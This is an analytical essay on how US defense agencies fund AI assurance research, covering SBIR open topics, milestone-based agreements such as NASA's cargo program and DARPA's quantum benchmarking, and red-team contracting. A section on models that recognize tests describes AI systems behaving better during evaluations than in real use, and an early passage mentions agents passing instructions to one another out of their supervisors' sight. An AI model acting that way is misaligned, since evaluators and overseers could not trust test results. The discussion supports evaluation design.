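Each topic in an SBIR call is a separate competition. A conventional topic specifies what the agency wants, sometimes in great detail. For example, the Air Force used one topic to ask for a cheap, durable material to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. Starting in May 2018, the Air Force also ran open topics, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The firm then used Phase I to look for a part of the Air Force that might buy it.

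The difference matters for AI assurance because an open topic lets a firm point out a danger that nobody at DOD had thought of, such as AI agents passing instructions to one another where their human supervisors can't see them. A conventional topic might ask for a tool that detects doctored images in a particular drone's camera feed.

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared the two kinds of topic. They had records of 21,365 Air Force proposals from 2003 to 2019. Their main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. They checked whether, by January 2023, each firm had won a DOD contract outside SBIR worth more than $50,000, raised venture capital, obtained a patent or won more SBIR awards.

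The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above and just below a cutoff. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, because good firms are more likely to win an award and also more likely to succeed without one. Three Air Force evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the highest total down until the money ran out. The lowest-scoring winner and the highest-scoring loser were probably very similar firms, and a slightly larger budget would have funded both. If winners near the cutoff did much better afterward than losers near it, the award is the likely reason.

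In simplified form, the researchers estimated

Outcome = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + adjustments for rank, score and topic.

"Award" is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, and "Open" is 1 for an open topic and 0 for a conventional one. The effect of winning is β₁ for a conventional award and β₁ + β₂ for an open award. For later DOD contracts, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points and β₂ was 20.0, so winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a contract by 11.4 points. The table gives all five results.

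| Later outcome | Share of all firms in the sample | Effect of winning a conventional award | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOD contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 points | +11.8 points |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 points | +8.9 points |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | −1.4 points | +7.0 points |
| Two or more further SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 points | −0.7 points |

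Conventional awards had no positive effect on contracts, venture capital or patents. The estimates for contracts and venture capital were negative but not statistically significant. The main effect of a conventional award was to help a firm win more SBIR awards. This result was only weakly significant in the main sample but clearer in the much larger set of conventional proposals from 2003 to 2016.

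The open awards were also much smaller, paying about $50,000 for three months' work, while conventional awards paid $150,000 for nine. Howell and colleagues suggest that $50,000 and a short report could make so much difference to a company because the award gave it a way to find a military customer and prove that its product was useful. The company could then show investors that a very large buyer was interested. About half of the winners' later DOD contracts came from outside the Air Force, so the benefit spread beyond the office that paid for the award.

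Anduril, the best-known winner, received its first government contract through an open topic in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Its success is weak evidence that the award helped, since Anduril already had venture capital and might have done just as well without the $50,000.

### How far to trust the comparison

The basic design looks sound. Firms didn't bunch just above the cutoff, as they might have if evaluators had been moving favorites above it, and winners and losers near the cutoff had similar histories. About 81% of applicants had at least one score inconsistent with their final result (a loser might have beaten some winners on technology, for example), so a single evaluator would have had trouble fixing the outcome.

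The estimates are imprecise, though. The 20-point gap between open and conventional awards for DOD contracts has a standard error of 9.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points. When the researchers used all the proposals since 2003, the gap shrank to 9.4 points. The open results also come from only six competitions, which makes it harder to calculate the uncertainty reliably. In an alternative test limited to firms within two places of the cutoff, the probability of seeing such a gap in contracts by chance was about 5% or 7%, depending on the adjustments. The results for venture capital held up better.

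A regression discontinuity also applies most directly to firms near the cutoff. About half of applicants to open topics won, compared with roughly one in six for conventional topics, so the marginal winners ranked lower in the open competitions. However, Howell and colleagues found no sign that awards affected the top 15% of winners differently.

A harder problem is that firms weren't randomly assigned to programs, even though chance roughly decided which applicants near the cutoff won. Firms that applied to open topics were more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley and to have raised venture capital before. Open awards may have worked better because they went to firms better placed to use them.

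The researchers checked this in several ways. The results barely changed when they accounted for each firm's age, size and technology. Among 507 firms that had applied to conventional topics and later applied to an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a DOD contract by about 15 percentage points, although the effect on venture capital was smaller and no longer clearly different from zero. The researchers also compared conventional topics with one another, using the variety of the proposals to measure how specific each topic was. Winners of broader topics obtained more and better patents than winners of narrower ones. These checks make it likely that openness itself helped, but some of the difference may still come from differences in who applied.

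The study's main measure of military success is also cruder than it sounds. Howell and colleagues describe a later DOD contract as "technology adoption," but they could link the contract only to the firm and not to the SBIR project. A firm that studied drone software in Phase I and then sold DOD some batteries would count as a success. (Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid government adviser during the research, though the score data would have been hard to get otherwise.)

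In 2022, Congress required every part of DOD with an SBIR program to run at least one open topic a year, modeled on the Air Force's. All SBIR awards at the National Science Foundation come through open topics.

### Firms that keep winning

Firms are more likely to win further SBIR awards after a conventional win, which supports a common complaint about "SBIR mills," firms that depend on research awards and rarely sell anything. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) is more favorable to repeat winners. From fiscal 2012 to 2023, 55% of the firms that won a DOD Phase I award won only one. Firms with more than 50 Phase I awards in the preceding five years received 13% of the total. From 2012 to 2018, about 60% of their Phase I projects went on to Phase II, compared with 45–50% for other firms. The review committee concluded that limiting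 such firms' awards might harm defense innovation.

Reaching Phase II is only success within SBIR, however, and a firm can be very good at winning SBIR awards without producing anything that DOD goes on to buy. The figures don't refute the complaint, but they show that the heaviest users are few. Their share of the Air Force's Phase I awards fell from 12.7% to 6.4% over the period, and the committee linked the fall to open topics.

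The SBA has proposed a stricter test for frequent winners. Under its notice, a firm with, for example, 30 Phase II awards over five years would have to earn at least 33% of its revenue outside SBIR, rising to 50% from fiscal 2028. A firm that fell short couldn't apply for new Phase I or direct-to-Phase-II awards for a year. The SBA planned to start on November 15, 2026. Phase III revenue and other government contracts would count toward the target, according to Coughter's summary for the innovation policy group SSTI. An assurance firm that sells only to the government could therefore pass if agencies buy its finished tools as well as fund its research.

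### How many firms to invite

Once an agency has chosen a topic, it has to decide how many firms to pay. Bhattacharya (2021) studied this question in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, using the Navy's SBIR contracts. The Navy treats SBIR as a contest in stages. It pays several firms for research, drops some after Phase I and buys from at most one.

Nobody has randomly varied the number of contestants in the Navy's program, so Bhattacharya built a mathematical model of the contest and fit it to the contract data to estimate how much research costs, how uncertain its results are, and how much of the benefit the winning firm keeps. In the model, more effort in Phase I makes a valuable product more likely, and more effort in Phase II makes it cheaper to deliver. DOD buys the finished product only if its value to DOD, v, is greater than the cost of delivering it, c. DOD and the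 firm then divide the surplus, v − c.

Suppose a test suite is worth $15 million to DOD and costs the firm $5 million to deliver. The surplus is $10 million. If the firm keeps half, DOD pays $10 million and each side gains $5 million. Bhattacharya could see only the price, but a price of $10 million implies that the product cost less than that to deliver and was worth more to DOD. Bhattacharya also used the amount of research in Phase II, because a firm should spend more on a project when it expects a larger reward.

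Bhattacharya estimated that firms keep about half the surplus and that Phase II outcomes are considerably more uncertain than Phase I outcomes. An agency that continues with only one firm after Phase I is therefore choosing a winner while most of the uncertainty remains.

The model also estimated how other rules would change the total surplus, net of all research costs. Inviting more firms into the later phases would raise it by 25%, according to Bhattacharya's summary for Microeconomic Insights. Letting the winner keep 61% of the surplus would raise it by 11%, and making firms share their Phase I breakthroughs would raise it by 47%. The best possible design would almost double it, but would require charging firms fees to take part and letting them keep the entire surplus, which few agencies would consider.

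DOD would lose from all these changes. To see why, take an invented example in which one more Phase II contestant costs DOD $800,000 and raises the expected surplus from the final product by $1.2 million. Society gains $400,000. But DOD pays the full $800,000 and receives only half of the $1.2 million, so it loses $200,000 while the firms gain $600,000. By the model's estimate, if DOD cared only about its own return, it would cut competition to about half its current level and let firms keep only 34% of the surplus.

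These figures depend heavily on the model, which assumes that firms choose their research spending to maximize profit and that DOD buys any product worth more than it costs. In practice, program offices often don't buy useful products because nobody budgeted for them. The results also come from one military service over one period. The general point is still convincing, because an agency that pays the whole cost of extra competition but receives only part of the benefit will tend to invite too few firms.

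The case for inviting more firms is probably stronger for AI assurance. The Navy needs only one design for a ship part, but DOD may have good reason to buy two evaluation suites, because they can catch different flaws. Conflicting results on the same model would also be useful to know about. Other agencies and AI companies may benefit from a better test too, but a DOD program office has little reason to count those benefits when it decides how many firms to pay.

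Carril and colleagues' study of small DOD contracts found that advertising the contracts more widely brought in low bidders who later performed badly. SBIR largely avoids that problem, at least in the Air Force, where evaluators ignore a proposal's price as long as it is below the maximum.

### Assurance work that has no commercial market

Open topics favor products that a firm can also sell to civilian customers. Air Force evaluators score each proposal's commercial potential, and the study counts venture capital and patents as successes. The advantage of open topics was larger among firms outside aerospace and defense, which suggests that a civilian market is part of the reason they work. Some assurance products have a civilian market, such as software that monitors AI agents for the companies that use them. A firm that already sells such software could use an open topic to find a military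 customer, and the Air Force evidence applies fairly well to it.

It applies much less well to research that nobody can sell. A mathematical result of the kind DARPA sought in its AIQ program is worth most when anyone can use it for free. A secret set of questions about chemical weapons has perhaps a handful of possible buyers. If a lab produced either one but raised no venture capital and filed no patents, the award would count as a failure by Howell and colleagues' measures, even if the work had prevented a disaster. The study didn't measure such research, so it can't show that open topics would be bad at producing it. But a lab proposing it under an open topic would probably get a low commercial score.

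"Commercial" can include sales to the government, so this problem is smaller for a tool that DOD would buy. It helps if the firm finds a DOD office that wants the tool before applying and explains in the proposal which programs could use it. SBIR is the wrong program for research with no buyer, and a grant or a research OTA makes more sense.

A broad conventional topic may be the best choice for assurance tools that DOD needs but commercial buyers don't. For instance, CDAO could ask for ways to detect when an AI agent exceeds its permissions and let applicants choose the method. Firms would then know that a buyer exists, which they wouldn't learn from an open topic. The results on broad and narrow topics also suggest that leaving the method open encourages more original work, though those results mostly concern patents. Broader topics also seemed to lead to more DOD contracts, but the difference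 wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the firms' age, size and technology.

The official who writes the topic should also consider who will pay for Phase III, because a prototype evaluation suite is of little use if no program has money to run and update it. Naming a program willing to pay for those updates gives applicants a better reason to do good work than a larger Phase I award would.

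## Paying by milestone

An agency that funds a lab through an OTA, an SBIR award or an ordinary contract can cover the lab's expenses as they arise or pay a fixed amount for each completed milestone. Milestone payments spare the government from paying for failed work, but only if someone can tell whether the work failed, which is often difficult in AI assurance research.

### What a payable milestone contains

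A payable milestone needs an event, evidence that the event happened, someone to judge that evidence, a payment, a deadline and a right to stop the work. NASA's 2006 *Space Act Agreement* with Rocketplane Kistler, a company developing a reusable rocket, is a good example, with 15 milestones. (Space Act agreements are NASA's form of other transaction.) The table compares one of the 15 with an invented milestone for a tool that monitors AI agents.

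| Element | NASA's fourth milestone for Rocketplane Kistler | Invented milestone for a monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The company closes a second round of private financing | The tool flags at least 90 of 100 planted cases of an agent exceeding its permissions, with at most 5 false alarms in 100 normal sessions |
| Evidence | Financing documents and a bank statement showing the first payment | Full logs of a test on the agency's own computers |
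| Judge | NASA, within 30 days | A test team from outside the office buying the tool, within 30 days |
| Payment | $7.5 million | $900,000 |
| Deadline | February 2007 | Month 12 |
| Right to stop | NASA may end the agreement 30 days after written notice of failure | The agency may end the agreement if the tool also fails one retest |

The invented milestone limits false alarms because a tool that flagged every session would catch all 100 planted cases.

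Rocketplane Kistler had to give NASA 30 days' notice of each milestone so that an official could attend or collect the documents. If the two sides disagreed about the result, their staff would try to settle it first. If they couldn't, NASA's program manager and the company's chief executive would try, and if they also failed, a senior NASA official would decide. A lab whose findings might embarrass the agency funding it should ask for a more independent judge.

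A bank statement is hard to dispute, but some of the technical milestones had much vaguer criteria. For example, the criterion for the company's system requirements review was "successful completion" of the review. NASA could accept this because it had a written engineering standard for such reviews. AI red teaming has no equally settled standard, so "successful completion of a red-team exercise" could mean almost anything.

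### Reimbursing costs instead

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the performer's allowable expenses up to a limit, often with a fee on top. The performer promises a serious effort and receives the money even if the research fails. These contracts suit work whose cost or result nobody can predict, but the performer needs an accounting system that can show what it spent on the project.

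With fixed milestone payments, the government doesn't need to know what the work cost. In its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler, NASA gave up the right to audit the company's financial records, although Congress's auditors could still examine related records. The risk is that the government overpays. If a lab spends $200,000 to reach a milestone that pays $900,000, it keeps the difference.

A lab that recovers its costs also loses little by continuing a failing project, whereas a lab working toward a milestone payment spends its own money and has good reason to stop when success starts to look unlikely.

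### A worked example

In this invented example, a lab develops a monitoring tool in three stages:

| Stage | Cost to the lab | Chance of success | Payment on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 million | 0.8 | $0.4 million |
| 2 | $0.5 million | 0.6 | $0.9 million |
| 3 | $0.9 million | 0.5 | $2.0 million |

Work stops at the first failure, and the government pays nothing for the failed stage.

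In general, let cᵢ be the cost of stage i, pᵢ the chance of success once the lab reaches it, and mᵢ the payment. The chance of reaching stage i is the chance that every earlier stage succeeds:

Rᵢ = p₁ × p₂ × … × pᵢ₋₁, with R₁ = 1.

The expected amounts, added up over all stages, are

Expected government outlay = Σ Rᵢ × pᵢ × mᵢ

Expected performer cost = Σ Rᵢ × cᵢ

The lab pays for every stage that it starts, but the government pays only for stages that succeed. Here the chances of reaching the three stages are 1, 0.8 and 0.48, so in millions of dollars:

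Expected government outlay = (1 × 0.8 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9) + (0.48 × 0.5 × 2.0) = 1.232

Expected performer cost = (1 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.48 × 0.9) = 1.132

On average, the lab makes a profit of $100,000. But it loses money in three of the four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Lab spends | Government pays | Lab's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 fails | 20% | $0.3 million | $0 | −$0.3 million |
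| Stage 2 fails | 32% | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | −$0.4 million |
| Stage 3 fails | 24% | $1.7 million | $1.3 million | −$0.4 million |
| All stages succeed | 24% | $1.7 million | $3.3 million | +$1.6 million |

The largest possible loss is $0.4 million. For any agreement, this figure is the highest result, across all stages, of subtracting the payments for earlier stages from the total costs through that stage. A firm with 20 such projects could expect profits on some to cover losses on the others. A small lab with only one project has a 76% chance of losing money, even though the average result is a profit.

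If the government instead reimbursed the lab's costs with no fee, it would expect to pay $1.132 million, which is $100,000 less than with milestone payments. In return for the slightly higher expected cost, milestone payments let it pay less whenever the project fails. It also needs to have $3.3 million available in case everything goes well, although it expects to spend only about a third of that.

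The size of the last payment affects whether the lab finishes. After stage 2, the lab can spend $0.9 million for a 50% chance of $2.0 million, which is worth $1.0 million on average, so it should continue. If the last payment were only $1.7 million, the average return would be $0.85 million, less than the cost, and the lab would do better to stop and keep the $500,000 it had already made. If an agency pays too much for the early, easy stages, the lab may never attempt the difficult one.

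Milestone payments also let the lab act on information the government doesn't have. If its researchers privately conclude after stage 2 that their chance of success is 0.4 rather than 0.5, the lab will probably stop, because stage 3 no longer makes financial sense. This saves the government money if it wants only a working tool. If it also wants to know why the tool doesn't work, it has to pay for that separately.

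### NASA's cargo program

In 2006, NASA chose Rocketplane Kistler and SpaceX for its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services program, which paid companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. Rocketplane Kistler's agreement let it earn up to $206.8 million, but only $60.6 million depended on flights. The rest depended on plans, reviews, financing and finished hardware, so the company didn't have to fund all the work itself until launch.

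The company completed its first three milestones, worth $32.1 million in total: a briefing on its plans, a first round of financing and the system requirements review. The second financing round was due in February 2007. SpaceNews reported that the company missed this milestone in late May, so NASA had apparently allowed it extra time. Two months later, NASA's program manager still had not set a new deadline, according to *NASA Shows Patience as Private Spaceflight Firm Hunts Financing*.

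NASA sent formal notice of failure on September 7 and ended the agreement in October. By then the company had also missed a critical design review for its cargo module, as FlightGlobal reported. The company contested the decision, according to *Rocketplane Kistler Appeals NASA Decision to Terminate COTS Agreement*, but NASA went ahead with a new competition for the remaining $174.7 million.

NASA had paid about 16% of the agreement's value and received no rocket. But because of the financing milestone, NASA learned that the company couldn't fund its share before paying for most of the project. Under the other agreements, SpaceX first delivered cargo to the station in 2012, and Orbital Sciences, which won the new competition, did so in 2013.

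The program is good evidence that an agency can stop paying one firm and move the money to another. It is weaker evidence that milestone payments cause success, because it involved only three companies and nobody knows how they would have done under ordinary contracts. NASA's patience also shows that an agency with a right to stop can still use its judgment. Under the agreement, NASA had to consult the company about the cause of a failure and allow for delays outside the company's control. An AI lab would want similar protection in case a developer withdrew access to a model halfway through a test.

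A financing milestone would usually make little sense for AI assurance, because investors' interest doesn't show that a test is any good, and a nonprofit has no investors. It might still help DOD judge whether a software company will survive long enough to maintain a monitoring tool.

### Fusion power

The Department of Energy (DOE) modeled its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program partly on NASA's cargo program. In May 2023 it selected eight companies to design pilot fusion power plants. DOE (2025) explains that independent experts check each milestone before the government pays, and that each company covers more than half the cost of meeting its milestones. One of the eight, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), pays more than two-thirds. NASA invested $788 million in its cargo program, according to CFS, while DOE initially committed a total of $46 million to the eight companies.

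Agreeing on the milestones took a long time. According to the American Nuclear Society's article *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025), DOE announced the end of "protracted negotiations" over the program's metrics in June 2024, 13 months after selecting the companies.

By January 2025, three companies had completed early technical milestones. Thea Energy, for instance, had designed, built and operated a superconducting magnet coil, and Realta Fusion had modeled how its device would confine fuel. All eight were working on preliminary plant concepts, which DOE expected around the end of 2025. In June 2026, DOE approved the concept from Xcimer, a laser fusion company. Xcimer then finalized an agreement for up to $30.5 million more, payable as it reaches further milestones, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones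 award* (2026).

The eight companies had raised more than $350 million in private money by early 2025, and DOE suggests that its approval of milestones helps them attract investors. It probably does, but DOE chose companies that investors were already likely to back, so the total doesn't show how much it helps. The program hasn't produced a power plant yet, and Xcimer hopes to supply electricity in the mid-2030s. Outsiders can't easily judge the interim results because DOE keeps the companies' exact targets confidential.

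NASA's and DOE's partners accepted payments below their costs because they hoped to sell launches or electricity later. The lab in the invented example expects no such sales, so its milestone payments have to cover its costs and its risk of failure. That is more realistic for most assurance research. A company selling monitoring software might accept less, but a nonprofit testing models for dangerous behavior usually couldn't.

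### Paying companies while testing their claims

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is closer to AI assurance because its main purpose is to check companies' claims. It aims to determine whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computing value exceeds its cost. A government team examines each company's design while DARPA pays the company to explain, develop and test it.

DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets out the payments for Stage A, which lasts six months and tests whether a company's quantum computer design is plausible. A company can receive up to $150,000 after a kickoff meeting in the first month, $500,000 after a design review in the fourth, and $350,000 after its final report in the sixth. Each payment requires a report, but the payment table doesn't require the design to be plausible, so a company can receive the full $1 million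 even if the government team concludes that its computer won't work.

Later stages pay much more, and DARPA has discretion over which companies enter them. In Stage B, which lasts about a year, the team examines a company's research plan, and the company can receive up to $15 million. In Stage C, the team tests components and prototypes over roughly three years, and the company can receive up to $300 million. Stage C payments in any year can't exceed half of what the company spends on developing its computer. This limit makes the company share the risk, but DARPA has to know the company's spending to apply it, which brings back some of the cost accounting that milestones usually avoid.

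DARPA (2025) named 16 companies in Stage A. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) listed 11 of them that November. Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti were not on it, and they were still missing from the list DARPA updated on October 8, 2026. DARPA lists only companies with active work, so a missing company may have withdrawn, joined another company or still be negotiating, and its absence doesn't prove that its design failed.

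Four of the eleven companies (Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ) moved to Stage C in October 2026. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot program. PsiQuantum had signed a $125 million agreement in July (Bennet, 2026, *PsiQuantum, DARPA Sign $125M QBI Agreement*). *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) reports about $200 million in new funding for the four new entrants, on top of more than $650 million that DARPA had already invested in potential suppliers. The new funding averages $50 million per company, far below the $300 million ceiling, so a ceiling is a poor guide to what a company will receive.

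DARPA says that several companies, one or none may succeed, and that it isn't trying to pick winners. But the program's managing director said in October that DARPA increasingly expects someone to build a useful quantum computer by 2033 (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). That expectation may be reasonable given the evidence, but DARPA has now spent a lot of money on the companies it is judging. An agency testing AI systems would face a similar conflict of interest if it had already chosen to deploy one of them.

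### Paying only from savings

In September 2026, CDAO signed an agreement that ties payment even more closely to results. Red Cell Partners, a firm that starts and funds technology companies, will cover all the upfront costs of offering AI products to DOD. Its companies will earn money only if they can prove they reduced DOD's costs. The OTA is worth up to $100 million in its first year, and a Red Cell spokesperson said it took about two years to develop (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model*).

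Red Cell gave the hypothetical example of an AI "audit agent" that would let the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts. The company that built the agent would receive a percentage of the savings. A lower bill would trigger the payment, so the parties would have to agree on what DOD would otherwise have spent. Canceling a contract that was about to end anyway shouldn't count as a saving. The parties should also check that the AI does the work as well as the consultants did.

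This model is a bad fit for most AI assurance research. A good red team may make a project more expensive by finding a flaw that someone has to fix, and nobody can measure the cost of an accident that didn't happen. A tool that automates routine testing could save money. But the easiest way to reduce the cost of testing is to test less, so the agreement would need a separate measure of how many flaws the cheaper process catches.

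### Benchmark scores

NASA could see whether a spacecraft reached the station. A lab can raise a benchmark score without improving the tool, for example by training it on the test cases, so the score is less objective than it may look.

Held-out tests are the usual remedy. The agency gives the lab some cases for practice and keeps others secret until the final test. The agency runs that test on its own computers so that the lab can't copy the secret cases. Scale keeps its DualChem questions private for much the same reason. The secret cases should include kinds of failure that are missing from the practice set, or the lab may build a tool that recognizes only the kinds it has practiced on.

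A tool that falls short of the pass mark can also pass by luck. In the invented milestone, a tool passes if it catches at least 90 of 100 planted cases. Ignoring false alarms, a tool that catches 88% of such cases on average would pass about one time in three. If the agency allowed three attempts, each with 100 new cases, the chance of at least one pass would be about 70%. With a single attempt on 600 cases and the same 90% pass mark, the chance would be only about 7%.

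Chance can also hurt the lab. A tool that catches 92% of cases would fail the 100-case test about 18% of the time, and the lab would lose a $900,000 payment it deserved. Both sides therefore benefit from a larger test. If they can't afford one, they could agree on partial payment for scores just below the target, so that a single case doesn't decide the whole payment.

If DOD paid a test maker only when a chatbot passed, the test maker would have a reason to write easy questions. DARPA's AIQ program avoids this because a researcher can meet its target by correctly predicting that a model will do badly.

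### Models that recognize tests

Some AI models can detect when someone is testing them, and a model may behave better during a test than in real use. Held-out cases don't solve this, because a model may still detect a test it has never seen from details such as an implausible company name or files with no ordinary clutter.

The lab can make its tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use, with private information removed. It can also measure how well the model recognizes tests by showing it a mixture of tests and real sessions and asking it to identify the tests. If half the sessions are tests, a model that is guessing will be right about half the time. A score of 90% would be a strong warning that good behavior in those tests may not continue outside them.

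A model that recognizes the tests could hide it and still score near 50%, so the lab should also compare the model's behavior in obvious tests with its behavior in more realistic ones. A large difference suggests that the model is responding to the test itself. A milestone can reasonably require these measurements, but it shouldn't require proof that the model never recognizes a test, since no lab could honestly provide it.

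### When testers find nothing

A null result is a test that doesn't find the problem it was looking for. How reassuring it is depends on how likely the test was to find the problem if it existed. Let q be the chance, before testing, that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and d the chance that the red team would find it. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is

q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)].

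Suppose the chance of a flaw before the search, q, is 50%. If the team had a 30% chance of finding the flaw, a null result lowers the chance that one exists only to 41%. If the team had a 90% chance, it falls to 9%. The share of planted flaws that the team finds gives an estimate of d, the chance that it would find a real one, but this estimate will be too high if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

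Large numbers of clean tests can also mislead. If a model behaves properly in 600 independent trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 5,000 failures. Even this estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use.

Paying by result is risky in AI assurance research. A red team paid for each flaw may report many trivial ones or split one flaw into five, while a team paid for a clean report has a reason not to look very hard. The best solution is usually to pay for a completed study, whatever it finds.

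DARPA's Stage A payments are the nearest precedent among these programs, but they aren't completely neutral because the companies are describing their own computers, and a favorable view may lead to millions more in Stage B. An AI agency can do better by hiring a lab with no stake in the model and not basing the lab's next award on whether its findings were welcome.

The contract needs a strict definition of "completed", or a lab could be paid for running a few careless tests. Before the work starts, the agency and the lab could agree on the model version, the types of attack, the minimum hours of expert effort and the method of analysis. The lab would then submit full logs, including failed attacks. The agency could also require the lab to find a certain share of planted flaws without telling it where they were. These terms would reward a careful search, whatever the lab concluded about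 the model.

Paying for completed work also reduces the lab's financial risk. If the lab in the worked example were certain of completing all three stages, payments totaling $1.7 million would cover its costs, compared with the $3.3 million it would receive for success under the original terms. But the government would take on the risk that the study is uninformative. This is a sensible trade when the question is important and the lab can't control the answer.

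### Independent replication

A second team can check whether a surprising result is real. It might rerun the original tests from the logs and code, which would catch mistakes in the analysis. It might instead write new tests of the same claim, which costs more but could reveal that the original result depended on a few unusual questions. Replicating every result would be wasteful, so an agency could reserve replication for results that will decide whether a system enters service.

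DARPA's quantum program has useful rules for the outside contractors on its evaluation team. They can't have ties to the main companies under evaluation or to those companies' direct competitors, and they can't publicly release confidential information. Evaluators this independent may be hard to find in AI, because many of the people who understand the leading models work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them.

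The second team also needs access to the same model. A developer may update or retire a model within months, so the agreement should require the developer to preserve the tested version, or at least keep it available until the replication is finished. The parties should decide in advance how close the two teams' results must be, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

An agency could hold back part of the final payment until the second team finishes, but the first lab shouldn't have to wait indefinitely if that team is slow. The agency could have a fixed period to decide, like NASA's 30 days, with payment due automatically if it doesn't respond. The lab should also keep the payment if it followed the agreed method and the replication gives a different answer. Honest research sometimes doesn't replicate, and the disagreement is useful evidence about the model or the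 test.

### When a new model makes the goal obsolete

If everyone moves to a new model before a lab finishes testing the old one, the agency would still pay the lab for reaching the milestone but would learn little about the systems it uses.

One remedy is to define the target by a rule instead of naming three models at the start. For instance, the agreement could require tests on the three most capable models available to DOD 60 days before the deadline. This keeps the result relevant but makes the lab's costs harder to predict. In the worked example, if a new model cut the chance of success in stage 3 from 0.5 to 0.25, the average return on that stage would fall to $0.5 million. The lab would have no financial reason to spend $0.9 million on it unless the payment rose above $3.6 million or the parties changed the target.

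Planned renegotiation points deal with this more flexibly. DARPA negotiates each stage of its quantum program separately and intends to start negotiating before the previous stage ends, so that work isn't interrupted. DOE also postpones negotiating its later fusion milestones. Six months, the length of DARPA's Stage A, is probably a better interval for AI work than the 18 months of DOE's first period.

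In a renegotiation, a lab with the only working tool could demand a much higher price, and an agency could keep changing the goal until the lab ran out of money. The original agreement should therefore list what the parties may change, such as the models, the number of tests and the payment, and set a time limit for talks. If negotiations took 13 months, as the fusion program's did, an AI lab could easily miss an entire generation of models. If the talks fail, the lab could deliver what it has finished and keep the payments it has earned, and the agency could hire someone else to test the new model.

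## What AI assurance work has been bought this way

In January 2026 the Army signed an OTA for AI assurance research, with payments tied to milestones. The agreement is worth about $6.3 million if the Army goes ahead with every milestone, according to DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* (2026). Few other purchases are this easy to identify, because agencies rarely label their spending as AI assurance and often don't publish what they received.

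### Research on how AI systems behave

The Army's project is called Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense (GUARD). Its software would map how an autonomous system's inputs, actions and surrounding events lead to one another, so that analysts can look for unexpected behavior before, during and after a field test. For instance, an analyst might find that a drone turns toward friendly troops if it loses its radio signal just after seeing a decoy. Testers who tried each condition separately would miss this. The Army wants to use the software to draw up "risk profiles" of its AI systems.

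Battelle, a large nonprofit research organization, received the award through Advanced Technology International, which manages consortia of organizations through which agencies can issue OTA work. If the software succeeds, the Army expects to award further contracts without competition. No results are public yet. The award notice also lists other expected prototype work, including launchers and warhead parts, and it is unclear whether the $6.3 million pays for any of it.

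DARPA wants to pay for more basic research through its CLARA program. It wants researchers to combine machine learning and automated reasoning, which reaches conclusions by explicit logical steps, in a single system, so that a person could check the proof behind an answer. Developers often attach a separate reasoning program to a language model to make it more reliable, but DARPA's *CLARA* page calls this a limited way of providing assurance. Proposals were due in April 2026, and each project can receive up to $2 million over two years. DARPA will pay for demonstrations, reports and participation in events such as hackathons, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. A team could complete most of these even if its theory proved disappointing.

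CLARA also suggests that a prototype OTA can cover more fundamental research than the statute's wording implies. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by its program manager, Grosof (2026), puts the work in category 6.1, DOD's budget label for basic research. DARPA still chose prototype OTAs, probably because the teams have to write software that demonstrates their ideas. A lab with a theoretical idea could propose the same arrangement elsewhere in DOD and avoid being expected to match the government's contribution, as it would be under a research OTA.

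### Tests for language models

In 2024 CDAO hired Scale AI under a one-year agreement to work out how DOD should test language models. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing*, Scale would work with DOD staff to write questions and reference answers, and reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one from a capable person in the military. Scale would keep the questions and answers secret and use them to score existing models. CDAO would also receive model cards, which are short documents on what each model is suited for. The longer-term aim was for a deployed model to alert officials when it was being used outside the areas Scale had tested.

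Neither the price of Scale AI's testing deal with CDAO nor the type of agreement used is public. A prototype OTA seems likely, because Harris (2025) wrote for Scale that September, in *From Prototype to Production*, that the company had spent two and a half years working with CDAO on "a series of prototype agreements," a period that includes the testing deal. But CDAO could instead have used the blanket purchase agreement for AI testing listed on Scale AI's *Contracts* page, a standing arrangement under which agencies place orders with approved companies. Scale also won an OTA through Tradewinds, CDAO's online marketplace for AI products, but that one paid for data labeling, according to Tradewinds' *Scale AI awarded a new OTA, by the Department of Defense*.

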